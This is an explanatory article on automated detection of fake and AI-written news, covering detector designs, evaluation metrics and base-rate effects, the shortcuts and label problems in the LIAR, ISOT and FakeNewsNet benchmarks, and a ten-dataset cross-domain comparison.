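# Automated detection of fake and AI-written news: the benchmarks, how well detectors generalise, and the cost of their errors

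## Two questions a detector can answer, and how its answers are scored

Automated detection of fake and AI-written news uses software to screen news texts for falsehood, machine authorship, or both. Research on falsehood came first. In *SoK*, Xiao and Mayer (2023) reviewed 248 well-cited papers on misinformation detection, the earliest from 2009. Machine authorship became a practical concern around 2019, when language models, the programs that now run chatbots such as ChatGPT, began to produce passable news articles.

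A veracity detector predicts whether a news text is true or false. An authorship detector predicts whether a person or a language model wrote it. People and language models can both write true or false news, so there are four possible combinations. The examples below are invented and concern one town council.

| | True content | False content |
|---|---|---|
| **Human author** | A reporter sits through the meeting and writes that the council voted 5–2 to repair the Elm Street bridge. | A resident with a grudge against the mayor writes that the council voted to demolish the bridge. |
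| **Model author** | A newspaper has a language model turn the official minutes into a short report of the 5–2 vote, and an editor checks it. | A site that lives on advertising prompts a model for local stories and publishes a report that the bridge has collapsed. It has not. |

A perfect authorship detector would flag both articles in the bottom row, including the newspaper's accurate report, and would pass the resident's lie. A perfect veracity detector would flag both articles in the right-hand column. Both detectors would pass the reporter's article and flag the invented collapse, so they would score the same on a dataset that holds only those two kinds of article.

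Researchers have confused the two questions. The survey *Automatic Detection of Machine Generated Text* (2020) criticised existing detectors for relying on the assumption that a text's source determines whether it is fake. The assumption fails when an honest publisher generates true text by much the same process as a dishonest one, and when someone alters a genuine human article to make it false. The survey's evidence came from *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News* (2019), which tested stylometry, the statistical study of writing style. Style can help to identify who or what produced a text, but it is a much poorer guide to truth when the same model writes both the true articles and the false ones.

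Neither property is strictly yes-or-no. An article can be accurate in nine sentences and false in the tenth. A reporter can write a draft and have a model polish it, and whether that counts as machine-written depends on the definition. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) counts text that a model either generated or revised. The tool in *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) is meant to detect malicious machine-written text, and it excludes machine translation and grammar correction as legitimate uses. It also grades each sentence on a four-step scale from "highly likely human" to "highly likely machine generated".

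The safety concern behind this work is volume. A language model produces a news-like article in seconds and for almost nothing, while checking one still takes a person's time. In *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, a running count for NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues had identified 3,006 "AI content farms" in 16 languages by March 2026. Many of these sites publish dozens of articles a day. The technology news site The Decoder reported that the number had doubled within a year and was growing by 300 to 500 sites a month. NewsGuard lists a site if it publishes substantial AI content without significant human oversight, looks like an ordinary news site and doesn't clearly disclose its use of AI to readers. A site doesn't have to publish false claims to be listed, although false claims often start on these sites.

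Visokay and colleagues estimate that about 24% of crawlable web pages held AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, and that the share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025. A summer 2025 audit of American newspapers found a lower share, roughly 9% of articles. Human checking has not kept up. Xiao and Mayer put the volume on popular social networks at hundreds of thousands of posts a minute, and found that moderation still relies heavily on user reports and human moderators.

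### How a detector reaches a verdict

The word-frequency classifier is the oldest design and needs the least computation. It counts the words in an article and gives each one a weight, usually by TF-IDF, which gives a word more weight if it is frequent in the article and rare in the whole collection. A simple statistical model such as logistic regression then learns from labelled examples how strongly each word counts towards "false" or "true", adds up these contributions, and converts the sum into a probability. The classifier ignores word order, so it treats "the minister accused the judge" and "the judge accused the minister" as identical.

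A fine-tuned detector takes word order into account. It starts from a language model, commonly BERT or the related DeBERTa, that has already captured a good deal about English by being trained on large amounts of text. The model turns each piece of the article into a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words, and a small added layer converts these lists into a probability that the article is false. During training, the software compares this probability with the label for each of thousands of articles and adjusts the model's weights to reduce the error. Nobody specifies which features should count, so the detector can use any that separate the labels in the training data.

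A prompted detector gets no such training. The user gives a general language model the article and asks for a verdict, either with no examples (zero-shot) or with a few labelled ones in the prompt (few-shot). Dell'Oglio, Bondielli and colleagues (2026) tested three open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters this way in *An Experimental Comparison of the Most Popular Approaches to Fake News Detection*. They tried three wordings of the prompt on validation data before choosing one, since wording affects the answers. A prompted model judges from the text it is given and what it learned in its original training, so it has no independent knowledge of last night's events.

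Detectors that retrieve evidence try to fill that gap. Aletheia, a browser extension by Sallami and Aïmeur (2026), in *Verify as You Go*, works as follows:

1. GPT-4 extracts the main factual claim from the user's text and writes a search query.
2. The system takes the top ten Google results and discards any from a blacklist of 1,044 unreliable sites.
3. A language model compares each remaining source with the claim and marks it "support", "refute" or "unrelated".
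4. A further GPT-4 call combines these marks into a verdict of "real", "fake" or "not enough information", with a confidence score from 0 to 100 and a written explanation.
5. If the verdict is "not enough information" or the confidence is below 50, the system rewrites the query and searches again, for up to three rounds.

Of the four designs, this is the only one that compares the claim with anything outside the text and the model, and the only one with a built-in way of declining to answer. But its verdict can be no better than what the search returns, and in the first hours of a story there may be nothing to find. The blacklist also builds in a judgement about publishers before the system reads their articles. For whole articles, the alternative is usually a proxy for truth. Every article-level method in Xiao and Mayer's review relied on proxies such as emotional language, genre or topic.

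The two main kinds of authorship detector are those fine-tuned on labelled examples and those that need no such examples, and Visokay and colleagues used one of each. Open Pangram, the fine-tuned detector, is built on a small Llama model and trained on human and machine text. Binoculars, the other detector, relies on perplexity, which measures how improbable a sequence of words is according to a language model. Machine text tends to have lower perplexity than human text because its generator (the model that produced it) mostly picks words to which language models assign high probability. Binoculars compares the text's perplexity with a baseline computed from a second model. Human writing can also be predictable, for example when it uses a news outlet's stock phrases or the author is writing in a second language, so low perplexity is evidence of a machine author but not proof.

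There is also a limit that no design can pass. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, sets it out for the simplest case, in which each text comes either from a human source or from a machine source and both are equally likely beforehand. Suppose the detector knows exactly how probable every possible text is under each source. Its best policy is to choose the more probable source, and its average error is then

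lowest error = ½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 (the two sources produce the same texts with the same probabilities) to 1 (no text could come from both). At a TV of 0.9 the best possible detector still errs on 5% of texts. A longer text can carry more evidence and raise the TV, while paraphrasing can lower it. Real detectors do worse than the bound, because nobody knows the two distributions, and because there is no single "human writing" or "machine writing" for them to describe.

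### What a label refers to

Training and testing a detector both need texts that people have already labelled. *Yesterday's News* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2024) sorts the datasets by the size of the unit labelled.

Claim-level labels apply to single statements. They are the most reliable labels because experts check each statement, but they are expensive, and the statement loses the context it had in the original article. They also mostly leave out opinion and speculation, which nobody can verify but which make up a good part of what people read online.

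An article-level label covers a whole document, which is closer to what a reader or a platform has to judge, but it forces one verdict on many claims. If the story about the bridge vote gives the correct count and cost but invents a bribe, the label still has to be "true" or "false", and neither describes the whole story accurately.

Publisher-level labels take the least work to produce. Someone rates an outlet once, and every article it has published gets that rating, which makes datasets of millions of articles possible. The labels are noisy, though, because unreliable outlets run plenty of accurate stories, sometimes copied from news agencies, and reliable outlets make mistakes. A detector trained on these labels learns to recognise the kind of outlet an article comes from, and its makers hope this is an adequate substitute for judging whether the article is true.

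Many datasets mix article-level and source-level labels. They often take their false articles from fact-checkers, who examined each one, and their "true" articles from a few mainstream outlets, without checking them individually. The choice of authority also matters a great deal. Xiao and Mayer cite an analysis of news from the 2016 US election in which the share of misinformation in the same collection ranged from 2% to 40%, depending on which reference site supplied the labels.

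### Shortcuts and distribution shift

Suppose a team builds a dataset by that recipe. All its true articles come from one news agency, which opens every report with the name of a city in capitals, and all its false ones come from a dozen hoax sites, which never do. The team trains a detector on 80% of the articles and tests it on the rest, which is called an in-domain test. The detector scores 99% because it has learned to label articles that open with a city in capitals as true. A feature like this, which predicts the label in one dataset but has no bearing on truth, is called a shortcut.

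Now the team runs the detector on a local newspaper that opens its reports with the reporter's name. These articles differ from the ones the detector was trained on, which is called a distribution shift. The detector labels accurate stories about the school board as false and misses a hoax site that copies the agency's format. The 99% score did not reveal this weakness because the held-out articles had the same quirk as the training articles. Only a test on other data, called a cross-dataset test, would have exposed it. A distribution shift is not always harmful. If the detector had learned a feature that accompanies falsehood everywhere, the change of newspaper would have mattered much less.

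Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truth over Tricks*, tested 16 datasets for shortcuts of this sort, using four features: sentiment, style, topic and perplexity. For each feature, they built training data in which it correlated with the label, such as mostly negative false items and mostly positive true ones, and a test set with the correlation reversed. As a control, they trained the same detector on a random sample of equal size. On Pheme, a collection of social media rumours, a DeBERTa detector's accuracy fell from 89.7% in the control to 31.0% when sentiment was reversed, far worse than guessing. On GossipCop, a celebrity news dataset, reversing perplexity reduced accuracy from 79.1% to 25.6%. Accuracy hardly changed on other datasets, and in a few cases it rose. The test is deliberately harsh, since correlations seldom reverse completely in practice, but it shows that a detector will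 rely on sentiment or perplexity when these predict the label in its training data.

### Reading a confusion table

Most detectors give each article a score, and whoever runs the detector picks the threshold above which an article is flagged. Comparing the flags with the labels gives four counts, which form a confusion table. The table below is for a hypothetical veracity detector on a benchmark (a labelled dataset for comparing detectors) of 10,000 articles, half of them false. "Positive" means flagged as false.

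| | Flagged as false | Passed as true |
|---|---|---|
| **False articles (5,000)** | 4,500 true positives (TP) | 500 false negatives (FN) |
| **True articles (5,000)** | 250 false positives (FP) | 4,750 true negatives (TN) |

The usual measures all come from these four numbers.

- **Recall** is the share of false articles that the detector catches: TP / (TP + FN) = 4,500 / 5,000 = 90%. Another name for it is sensitivity.
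- **The false-positive rate** is the share of true articles that it wrongly flags: FP / (FP + TN) = 250 / 5,000 = 5%.
- **Precision** is the share of flags that are correct: TP / (TP + FP) = 4,500 / 4,750, or about 95%.
- **F1** is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 0.92. It runs from 0 to 1, and a low value of either ingredient drags it down.
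- **MCC**, the Matthews correlation coefficient, uses all four cells: (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)), here 0.85. It is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect classification.

The same calculations apply to an authorship detector, with "machine-written" in place of "false". Raising the threshold for flagging an article reduces the number of true articles wrongly flagged but increases the number of false ones missed, and lowering it does the reverse.

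F1 ignores true negatives, so it changes with which class is called positive and with the proportions of the classes. Verhoeven and colleagues prefer MCC for comparing experiments for that reason. MCC is the same whichever class is called positive, and although it still depends on the class proportions, it does so less than F1.

### When false articles are rare

Recall and the false-positive rate each describe one row of the table, so adding more true articles leaves both unchanged. Precision combines the rows. Write p for prevalence, the share of all screened articles that really are false, r for recall and f for the false-positive rate. Correct flags then make up p × r of all articles and wrong flags (1 − p) × f, which gives the formula that *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) states for rare events in general:

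precision = (p × r) / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

If the same detector screens 10,000 articles of which 1% are false, it catches 90 of the 100 false articles and wrongly flags 5% of the 9,900 true ones, which is 495. Of its 585 flags, 90 are correct, so its precision is about 15%. An editor who checks every flagged article will find more than five true ones for every false one.

| Prevalence | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision | F1 | MCC | Accuracy |
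|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 95% | 0.92 | 0.85 | 92.50% |
| 25% | 2,250 | 375 | 86% | 0.88 | 0.84 | 93.75% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% | 0.26 | 0.36 | 94.95% |

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, goes up while the flags become nearly useless. A program that flagged nothing would reach 99% accuracy in the bottom row. Schnell does almost the same calculation for an authorship detector with 95% recall and finds that a flag is right about 16% of the time at 1% prevalence and 95% of the time at 50%. Reading a detector's recall as the probability that a flag is right is an example of the base-rate fallacy. The ROC curve, a popular summary, plots recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold. It does not guard against this mistake because, as *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) notes from earlier work, such summaries do not depend on prevalence.

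Most benchmarks resemble the top row. In the ten datasets that Dell'Oglio and colleagues assembled, the share of fake items runs from 36% to 58%. Balanced classes make training convenient and scores easy to read, but precision and F1 scores measured on them do not carry over to a newsroom or a platform.

The prevalence of fake news that a detector would face in use depends on what it screens. Allen, Howland and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the fake news problem at the scale of the information ecosystem*, found that fake news made up about 1% of Americans' news consumption between 2016 and 2018. That figure is a share of time, including time spent watching television, and it relies on publisher-level labels for 98 websites, so it is only a rough guide to the share of articles. Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026) found that prevalence,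 weighted by views, ranged from about 1% of posts on LinkedIn to about 25% on TikTok. Its sample came from keyword searches on subjects that attract falsehood, such as health, migration and the war in Ukraine. A detector that screens only such material would face a much higher prevalence than one that screens everything, so at the same error rates a smaller share of the items it flags would be false alarms.

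Lowering the false-positive rate improves precision more than raising recall does. At 1% prevalence and a 5% false-positive rate, raising recall from 90% to 100% would lift precision only from 15% to 17%. With recall at 90%, the false-positive rate must fall to 0.9% for half of the flags to be right, and to 0.1% for nine in ten to be right. A benchmark with 500 true articles can barely measure a rate of 0.1%, because 0.1% of 500 is half an article.

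For the same reason, counting flags gives a distorted measure of how common false or machine-written news is. In the 1% example, the detector flags 5.85% of the articles, nearly six times the real share. Anyone who knows the two error rates can recover the real share by subtracting the false-positive rate from the flagged share and dividing the result by recall minus the false-positive rate. Here that is 0.0085 / 0.85, or 1%. Visokay and colleagues applied a more elaborate correction of this kind to their web pages. They used pages from before 2022, when hardly any machine text was online, to estimate how often their detectors flag human writing, and let the error rates vary with language, text length and type of site.

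## LIAR, ISOT and FakeNewsNet: what the early benchmarks measure

Three datasets from 2017 and 2018 still appear in new studies of veracity detectors. *Liar, Liar Pants on Fire* (Wang, 2017) introduced LIAR, a collection of short political statements. Ahmed and colleagues at the University of Victoria in Canada built ISOT (short for Information Security and Object Technology) from whole news articles. *FakeNewsNet* (Shu, Mahudeswaran and colleagues, 2018) combines political and celebrity news with the tweets that spread it.

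Detectors' scores vary widely across these benchmarks. Dell’Oglio and colleagues trained logistic regression on word frequencies and obtained an F1 of 0.56 on LIAR-PLUS (a later version of LIAR), 0.77 on a small collection of PolitiFact articles, and 0.99 on ISOT. Much of the difference comes from how the datasets' makers gathered and labelled their items.

| | LIAR | ISOT | FakeNewsNet |
|---|---|---|---|
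| **Maker, year** | Wang, 2017 | Ahmed and colleagues, 2018 | Shu and colleagues, 2018 |
| **Size** | 12,836 statements | 23,481 fake and 21,417 true articles | PolitiFact half: 432 fake, 624 real. GossipCop half: 5,323 fake, 16,817 real |
| **False items** | Statements with a low PolitiFact rating | Articles from websites that PolitiFact or Wikipedia had flagged | Articles behind claims that PolitiFact rejected; stories that GossipCop scored below 5 out of 10 |
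| **True items** | Statements with a high PolitiFact rating | Articles from Reuters | Articles behind claims that PolitiFact upheld; articles from E! Online |
| **Labels** | Claim-level, six grades | Publisher-level, two classes | Claim verdicts extended to articles; publisher-level for true celebrity news |
| **Time span** | Mostly 2007–2016 | Mostly 2016–2017 | Not stated; examples from 2018 |

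### LIAR: political statements

PolitiFact is an American fact-checking site whose editors rate statements by politicians and claims that circulate on social media. LIAR uses six of its grades: "pants on fire", "false", "barely true", "half true", "mostly true" and "true". The statements average 17.9 words and come from speeches, interviews, advertisements, debates and Facebook posts. Republicans made 5,687 of them and Democrats 4,150. Apart from "pants on fire", with 1,050 statements, the grades are about equally common.

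Wang tested how often a program could pick the right grade from the wording alone. Always choosing the most common grade gave the right answer for 20.8% of the test statements. Logistic regression reached 24.7%, and a convolutional neural network, which looks for informative short sequences of words, reached 27.0%. Adding all the available information about the speaker and the occasion raised accuracy to 27.4%. That is about five more correct answers on a test set of 1,283 statements, though Wang presented the improvement as significant. On the validation set, the same addition lowered accuracy.

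The information about speakers can also reveal a statement's label, as Wang pointed out. Each speaker has a "credit history", a count of past statements at each grade below "true", and the count includes the statement under test. If PolitiFact has rated a speaker only once, the history shows that statement's label. Researchers have to subtract the current statement before they use the history.

Eight years later, Hasan, Roy and Nafis (2025), in *Generalization Gaps in Political Fake News Detection*, ran nine standard algorithms on the same data, using only the text of the statements. The highest weighted F1, an average of the F1 scores for the six grades weighted by how common each grade is, was 0.32. The algorithm with that score had an accuracy of only 23.0%. Such a wide gap between the two measures is unusual, so accuracy is the safer basis for comparison with 2017. The best accuracy was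 26.2%, slightly below that of Wang's neural network.

Many researchers simplify the task by merging the top three grades into "real" and the bottom three into "fake", which places the border between the neighbouring grades "half true" and "barely true". On the two-way task, Hasan and colleagues got their best accuracy, 62.4%, from a linear support vector machine (SVM), a simple classifier that here worked from word counts. They compared it with 62% for RoBERTa, a more thoroughly trained relative of BERT, and concluded that larger models would not help much without outside knowledge. The comparison is loose because the RoBERTa figure comes from another study, *A Benchmark Study of Machine Learning Models for Online Fake News Detection* (2019). In that study's two-way version of LIAR, 56% of the statements are true, so a program that always answered "true" would score only about six points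 below the SVM.

Later models have not done much better from the text alone. On the two-way version of LIAR-PLUS, Dell'Oglio and colleagues measured an F1 of 0.63 for a fine-tuned DeBERTa. Their best result was 0.65, from Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model prompted with a few examples. A much larger model might score higher because its training data included PolitiFact's verdicts, most of which date from before 2017, but that score would reflect memory more than detection.

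Hasan and colleagues also found that XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, was 99.9% accurate on the training statements but 24.9% accurate on the test statements. Memorisation describes this better than their interpretation, shortcut learning, because a shortcut would have raised the test score too. XGBoost had apparently learned details of individual training statements that didn't help with new ones. Adding synthetic examples of the rarer grades brought no meaningful gain, so uneven class sizes don't explain the low scores.

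LIAR is difficult mainly because a bare statement contains little evidence about its own truth. One item is Donald Trump's remark, in the speech announcing his candidacy for president, that gross domestic product is "never below zero". PolitiFact rated it "pants on fire" because official figures, which the remark doesn't include, showed that growth had been below zero 42 times in 68 years. Another item is a headline about Republican senators who had pledged to abolish food stamps. It got the same rating because the story came from a parody site, which the headline doesn't reveal.

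The same words can also be true on one occasion and false on another. Suppose governors often say that unemployment in their state has fallen for three straight years, and are right 60% of the time. A classifier that sees only the sentence must give the same verdict every time, so it can be right at most 60% of the time, however large the model is. Wording can still help a classifier. PolitiFact rejected Nancy Pelosi's claim that "everybody" would pay lower rates under the health care law, partly because "everybody" means every person, and a classifier might learn that sweeping words go with low ratings. Such weak clues could account for the six points.

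*Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation* (2023) introduced LIAR-New, a successor to LIAR that also records whether each statement comes with enough context to judge it. *Web Retrieval Agents for Evidence-Based Misinformation Detection* (2024) describes the categories as "possible", "hard" and "impossible". In *Uncertainty Resolution in Misinformation Detection*, Orlovskiy, Thibault and colleagues (2024) categorised the missing information and had a language model ask the user for it. This raised macro F1, which counts every class equally, by more than 10 percentage points. *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation* (2024) assessed the quality of 45 datasets and found that items too ambiguous or incomplete to judge affect most of the datasets in the field.

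### ISOT: Reuters against unreliable websites

ISOT has the opposite problem, because its articles contain far too many clues to their labels. The true articles all come from the news agency Reuters. The fake ones come from websites that PolitiFact and Wikipedia had flagged as unreliable, according to the dataset's documentation, which *SEPSIS* (2023) summarises. Dell'Oglio and colleagues list ISOT as manually annotated, but the documentation describes labels that depend only on the website an article came from.

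Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, searched the dataset for traces of these origins.

| Trace | True articles | Fake articles |
|---|---|---|
| The text contains "(Reuters)" | 99.21% | 0.04% |
| Values in the "subject" field | politicsNews, worldnews | Six others, including left-news and Middle-east |
| Duplicate article texts | 225 | 6,026 |
| Texts shorter than 50 characters | 1 | 835 |
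| Typical words | said, factbox, names of weekdays | video, watch, featured image, Getty Images |

The first row is enough to build a detector that labels an article true if it contains "(Reuters)" and fake otherwise. By Verma's percentages, this rule would misclassify about 170 true articles and nine fake ones out of 44,898, for an accuracy of 99.6%. The two classes have no subjects in common, so a classifier given only the "subject" field scored an F1 of 1.0.

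Removing the obvious traces makes little difference. Verma deleted the subject field, the agency's name and the duplicates, but the F1 of a logistic regression fell only from 0.994 to 0.981. The duplicates had put copies of 19% of the test articles into the training data. When Verma then removed the 1,000 single words with the most weight in the classifier's decisions, F1 was still 0.926. Training on 543 articles gave 0.933. The real and fake articles differ in their whole manner of writing, which no word filter can remove. Reuters attributes statements and names the day on which things happened, while the other sites embed videos and credit pictures. *Interpretable Fake News Detection with Topic and Deep Variational Models* (2022) notes that the dataset's makers also left the punctuation and grammar mistakes in the fake articles.

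A classifier like this scores an article by its wording, without checking its claims. Changing "approved" to "rejected" in an accurate Reuters report that a parliament approved a budget would make the report false, but would alter only one word and the two word pairs around it. An average article contains about 190 of the words and pairs that Verma's classifier uses, and the rest would still look like Reuters, so the classifier would almost certainly still label the report "true". An accurate story on a local newspaper's website, with a video and a Getty Images credit, could be labelled fake.

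Verma tested how well the learned style transfers to new subjects. The training set combined fake articles under three of the subject labels with Reuters reports on American politics. The test set combined fake articles under the other three labels with Reuters world news. The best linear classifier fell from an F1 of 0.99 to 0.81. DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, fell from 0.999 to 0.26 because it labelled almost everything fake.

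Part of the drop comes from lower prevalence, because 12% of the new test articles were fake, compared with 46% in the original test. With the original proportions restored, the linear classifier scored 0.94 and DistilBERT 0.69. DistilBERT, the more powerful model, had come to depend more heavily on features that did not carry over to the new articles. Its score of 0.9995 on validation articles did not reveal this, because those articles came from the training subjects. Only one transformer was tested, and the subject labels mix topic with publisher, so the size of the drop may differ elsewhere.

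Training on the oldest articles and testing on the newest hardly affected the results, presumably because neither Reuters nor the other sites changed their style much in two years. When Verma applied the ISOT-trained models to LIAR, they ranked its statements little better than chance, although moving from articles to single sentences is a hard test.

Prompted models offer another check, because without labelled examples they cannot learn that "true" means Reuters in this dataset. Dell'Oglio and colleagues tested three such models on ISOT, which scored between 0.63 and 0.75. When one of them, Llama 3, was given a few labelled examples, its score rose from 0.73 to 0.88. So few examples could hardly have improved its general skill at judging news that much, so it had probably learned what the labels stood for.

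### FakeNewsNet: political claims and celebrity gossip

Shu and colleagues wanted to study how false stories spread as well as how they are written, so FakeNewsNet links each article to related tweets, replies and user profiles. The articles are divided into two parts, each named after the fact-checking site it draws on.

The political half of FakeNewsNet is built from PolitiFact's verdicts on individual claims. PolitiFact's report usually gives the address of the page where the claim appeared. The collection software downloaded that page and gave the whole article the claim's verdict. If the page had disappeared, the software looked for a copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, or used a Google search to find the most closely related article.

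This rule labels an article fake if one claim in it is false, so a detector learns to associate the article's accurate sentences with falsehood. The rule also labels an article real if one claim is confirmed, even if nobody checked the rest. Verhoeven and colleagues found the same practice in other datasets, including CoAID, a collection about Covid-19.

The celebrity half of FakeNewsNet relies on GossipCop, a site that scored entertainment stories from 0 (fake) to 10 (real). Shu and colleagues treated every story with a score below 5 as fake, but GossipCop often did not link to the original article, and its own headlines stated the correction, such as that Jennifer Aniston was not wearing Brad Pitt's engagement ring. To find the article that had started the rumour, the software removed "not" and other negative words from the headline and searched the web for the rest. This search can also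 return an article that only discusses the rumour, which would then be labelled fake.

True stories were harder to find because GossipCop existed to expose false ones, and almost 90% of its stories scored below 5. Shu and colleagues therefore collected articles from E! Online, an entertainment news site they considered trustworthy, and labelled them all as real. The fake articles come from 209 publishers, but by this account the real ones come from one. A detector can therefore do well by learning to recognise E! Online's style, and any false rumour that E! Online published would be labelled as real.

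The image counts in the paper also reflect how the articles were found. Nearly all the real celebrity articles have images (16,767 of 16,817), compared with 1,650 of the 5,323 fake ones. A program that labelled every article with an image real and every other article fake would be right 92% of the time without using the text. Text-only detectors don't use the images, but such a large difference suggests that the two classes differ in much besides truth.

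The first detectors had trouble with FakeNewsNet. Shu and colleagues' best text-only detectors reached 65% accuracy on the PolitiFact part and 72% on the GossipCop part. Adding the timing of tweets brought the PolitiFact figure to 69% but did not improve the best GossipCop result. Researchers have since added articles written by language models to both parts, which raises a separate problem covered in a later section.

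These experiments are difficult to repeat exactly. Twitter's rules did not allow Shu and colleagues to distribute the full data, so they published web addresses, tweet IDs and a program for downloading the rest. Pages and tweets disappear over time, so two teams that run the program a few years apart may get different datasets.

### How selection shapes the datasets

Much of the bias in these datasets arises because fact-checkers look for claims that might be false. This leaves dataset makers short of true articles, so many add some from a few mainstream publishers, which creates a shortcut like ISOT's. Verhoeven and colleagues list several datasets besides FakeNewsNet that were built this way. The false articles may come from a wider range of publishers. In the PolitiFact half of FakeNewsNet, 432 fake articles came from 301 publishers, perhaps because PolitiFact picks stories for their news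 value, regardless of who publishes them.

Many datasets also cover few events. ISOT is mostly political news from around the 2016 American election. One of the ten datasets that Dell’Oglio and colleagues used deals only with the 2019 fire at Notre-Dame cathedral in Paris. In such a collection, the name of a politician or a building may happen to appear mostly in false items, and a detector trained on it will treat that name as a sign of falsehood long after the event.

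Popular and clear-cut falsehoods are overrepresented too. A story usually reaches a fact-checker because many people have shared or reported it, and it gets a firm verdict only if someone can establish whether it is true. A false report about a town council that 200 people read will probably never enter a dataset, and neither will a misleading article in which every sentence is defensible. A detector's recall on famous hoaxes may therefore be a poor predictor of its recall on obscure or subtle ones.

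The benchmarks mostly leave out material that nobody can verify. Verhoeven and colleagues note that FakeNewsNet explicitly excludes it, that a dataset of BuzzFeed's fact-checks keeps it as a separate category, and that most dataset makers don't discuss it. A detector trained only on articles labelled "true" or "false" still has to assign one of those labels to a column of opinion or speculation.

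Datasets differ in how they label satire. Two of those in the comparison by Dell’Oglio and colleagues count it as real news, since its writers do not mean to deceive. LIAR's food stamp story, which also began as satire, has the lowest rating on the scale. A detector trained on one kind of dataset and tested on the other would be marked wrong for labelling satire as it was trained to. Dell’Oglio and colleagues repeated one of their analyses without the datasets that contain satire, and their overall conclusions held.

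### Why researchers still use them

The main defence of these datasets is that anything better would be hard to build. Each label in LIAR comes from a journalist's investigation, with a written explanation and links to the evidence. Wang checked a sample of 200 and agreed closely with PolitiFact (a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Earlier collections of this type had 221 statements and 300 rumours, too few to train most detectors. Verhoeven and colleagues, who are critical of existing datasets, accept that it is still not feasible to get expert labels for a collection of realistic size and variety. Dataset builders therefore have to give up some size, variety or label accuracy.

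A small, fixed dataset also allows fair comparisons. Hasan and colleagues divided LIAR into the same training, validation and test statements as Wang, so the figures from 2017 and 2025 can be compared directly. The figures are similar, which is a useful negative result because it indicates that changing the classifier makes little difference when the evidence is missing. Comparisons on ISOT are less informative, because nearly every method scores close to 100% and the remaining differences are weak evidence of which one judges news better. ISOT is still useful for studying shortcuts, because its flaws are large and easy to measure. Verma's experiments with linear classifiers took about twelve minutes on one computer.

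Verma recommends that anyone reporting a score on ISOT or a similar dataset also report three easy checks: the score from non-text fields alone, the score after training on 1–2% of the data, and the score on topics or publishers left out of training. For new datasets, Verma suggests collecting true and false articles from the same publisher, for instance by pairing stories that a newspaper later retracted or corrected with others it stood by. The newspaper's style would then no longer reveal the label.

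## Training on one dataset and testing on another: a comparison of ten datasets

Verma's experiments showed that a detector trained on ISOT relies on the house style of Reuters. To find out how common such failures are, Dell'Oglio and colleagues tested twelve methods on ten English datasets. Three are ISOT, LIAR-PLUS and the PolitiFact half of FakeNewsNet. The others hold celebrity gossip (Celebrity), posts about Covid-19 (Infodemic), articles and posts about Islam (Cidii), reports from the war in Syria (Fakes), coverage of the Notre-Dame fire (NDF), and American political articles, including satire (Horne and FakeVsSatire). The ten range from 326 articles in Horne to 44,271 in ISOT.

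The methods are three word-frequency classifiers, three older kinds of neural network, fine-tuned BERT and DeBERTa, three prompted models, and MERMAID, a detector designed for unfamiliar subjects. Dell'Oglio and colleagues call their scores F1, but the per-class figures in their supplement show that these scores, including those quoted in the previous section, equal accuracy. A coin toss would therefore score 0.50, and always choosing the more common label in each dataset would average 0.57.

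### Four designs and the situations they imitate

The four designs differ in how much the training data have in common with the test data. The last two columns give median scores for DeBERTa, the best fine-tuned detector, and for Qwen3-32B, the best prompted detector, with no examples in its prompt.

| Design | Training data | Test data | Situation it imitates | DeBERTa | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
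| Same dataset | About 60% of one dataset | A held-out 20% of the same dataset | A platform keeps labelling its own material and retrains its detector on it | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| One dataset to another | All of one dataset | Each of the other nine | A newsroom installs a detector that someone else built from a single collection | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| Mixed training | 100 false and 100 true items from each dataset | The remaining items of each dataset | A platform has a small labelled sample from every source it screens | 0.85 | 0.75 |
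| Leave one out | All of nine datasets | The tenth | A general-purpose detector meets a subject for the first time | 0.60 | 0.77 |

The second design uses 90 pairings of a training set and a test set for each trained method. The other trained methods had median scores between 0.50 and 0.52, so most detectors trained on one dataset were close to guessing on another.

Qwen3's score was bound to stay about the same across the four designs, because a zero-shot detector has no training data to change. For Qwen3, the designs differ only in which items it has to judge. It is more useful to compare the scores themselves, which were 0.77 for Qwen3 and 0.60 for DeBERTa on a dataset that DeBERTa had never seen.

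### How DeBERTa fails on a new dataset

The drop varies a good deal from one dataset to another.

| Dataset | Trained on the same dataset | Mixed training | Left out of training | True items flagged as false when left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISOT | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 9% |
| Cidii | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.44 | 95% |
| Infodemic | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 63% |
| NDF | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.47 | 83% |
| **Average of all ten** | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 59% |

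An average of 0.60 is only three points better than always giving the more common label. Most of the errors are true items flagged as false. On seven of the ten datasets, DeBERTa flagged more than half of the true items when that dataset was left out of its training. On Infodemic it caught 85% of the false posts but also flagged 63% of the true ones. At those rates, if 1% of the posts on a platform were false, only about one flag in 75 would be right.

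ISOT may explain these false positives. Dell'Oglio and colleagues pooled the nine training datasets without balancing their sizes, because a real operator would use all the data it had. ISOT therefore made up between 62% and 75% of the training items whenever another dataset was left out for testing. A detector trained mostly on ISOT could learn to treat anything unlike a Reuters report as false. The false-positive rates fit this explanation. The rate was lowest, at 9%, when ISOT itself was left out, and about 20% on Horne and PolitiFact, which hold political articles. It was 95% on Cidii and LIAR-PLUS, whose short texts look nothing like Reuters reports. Nobody has tested the explanation by repeating the experiment with a smaller share of ISOT.

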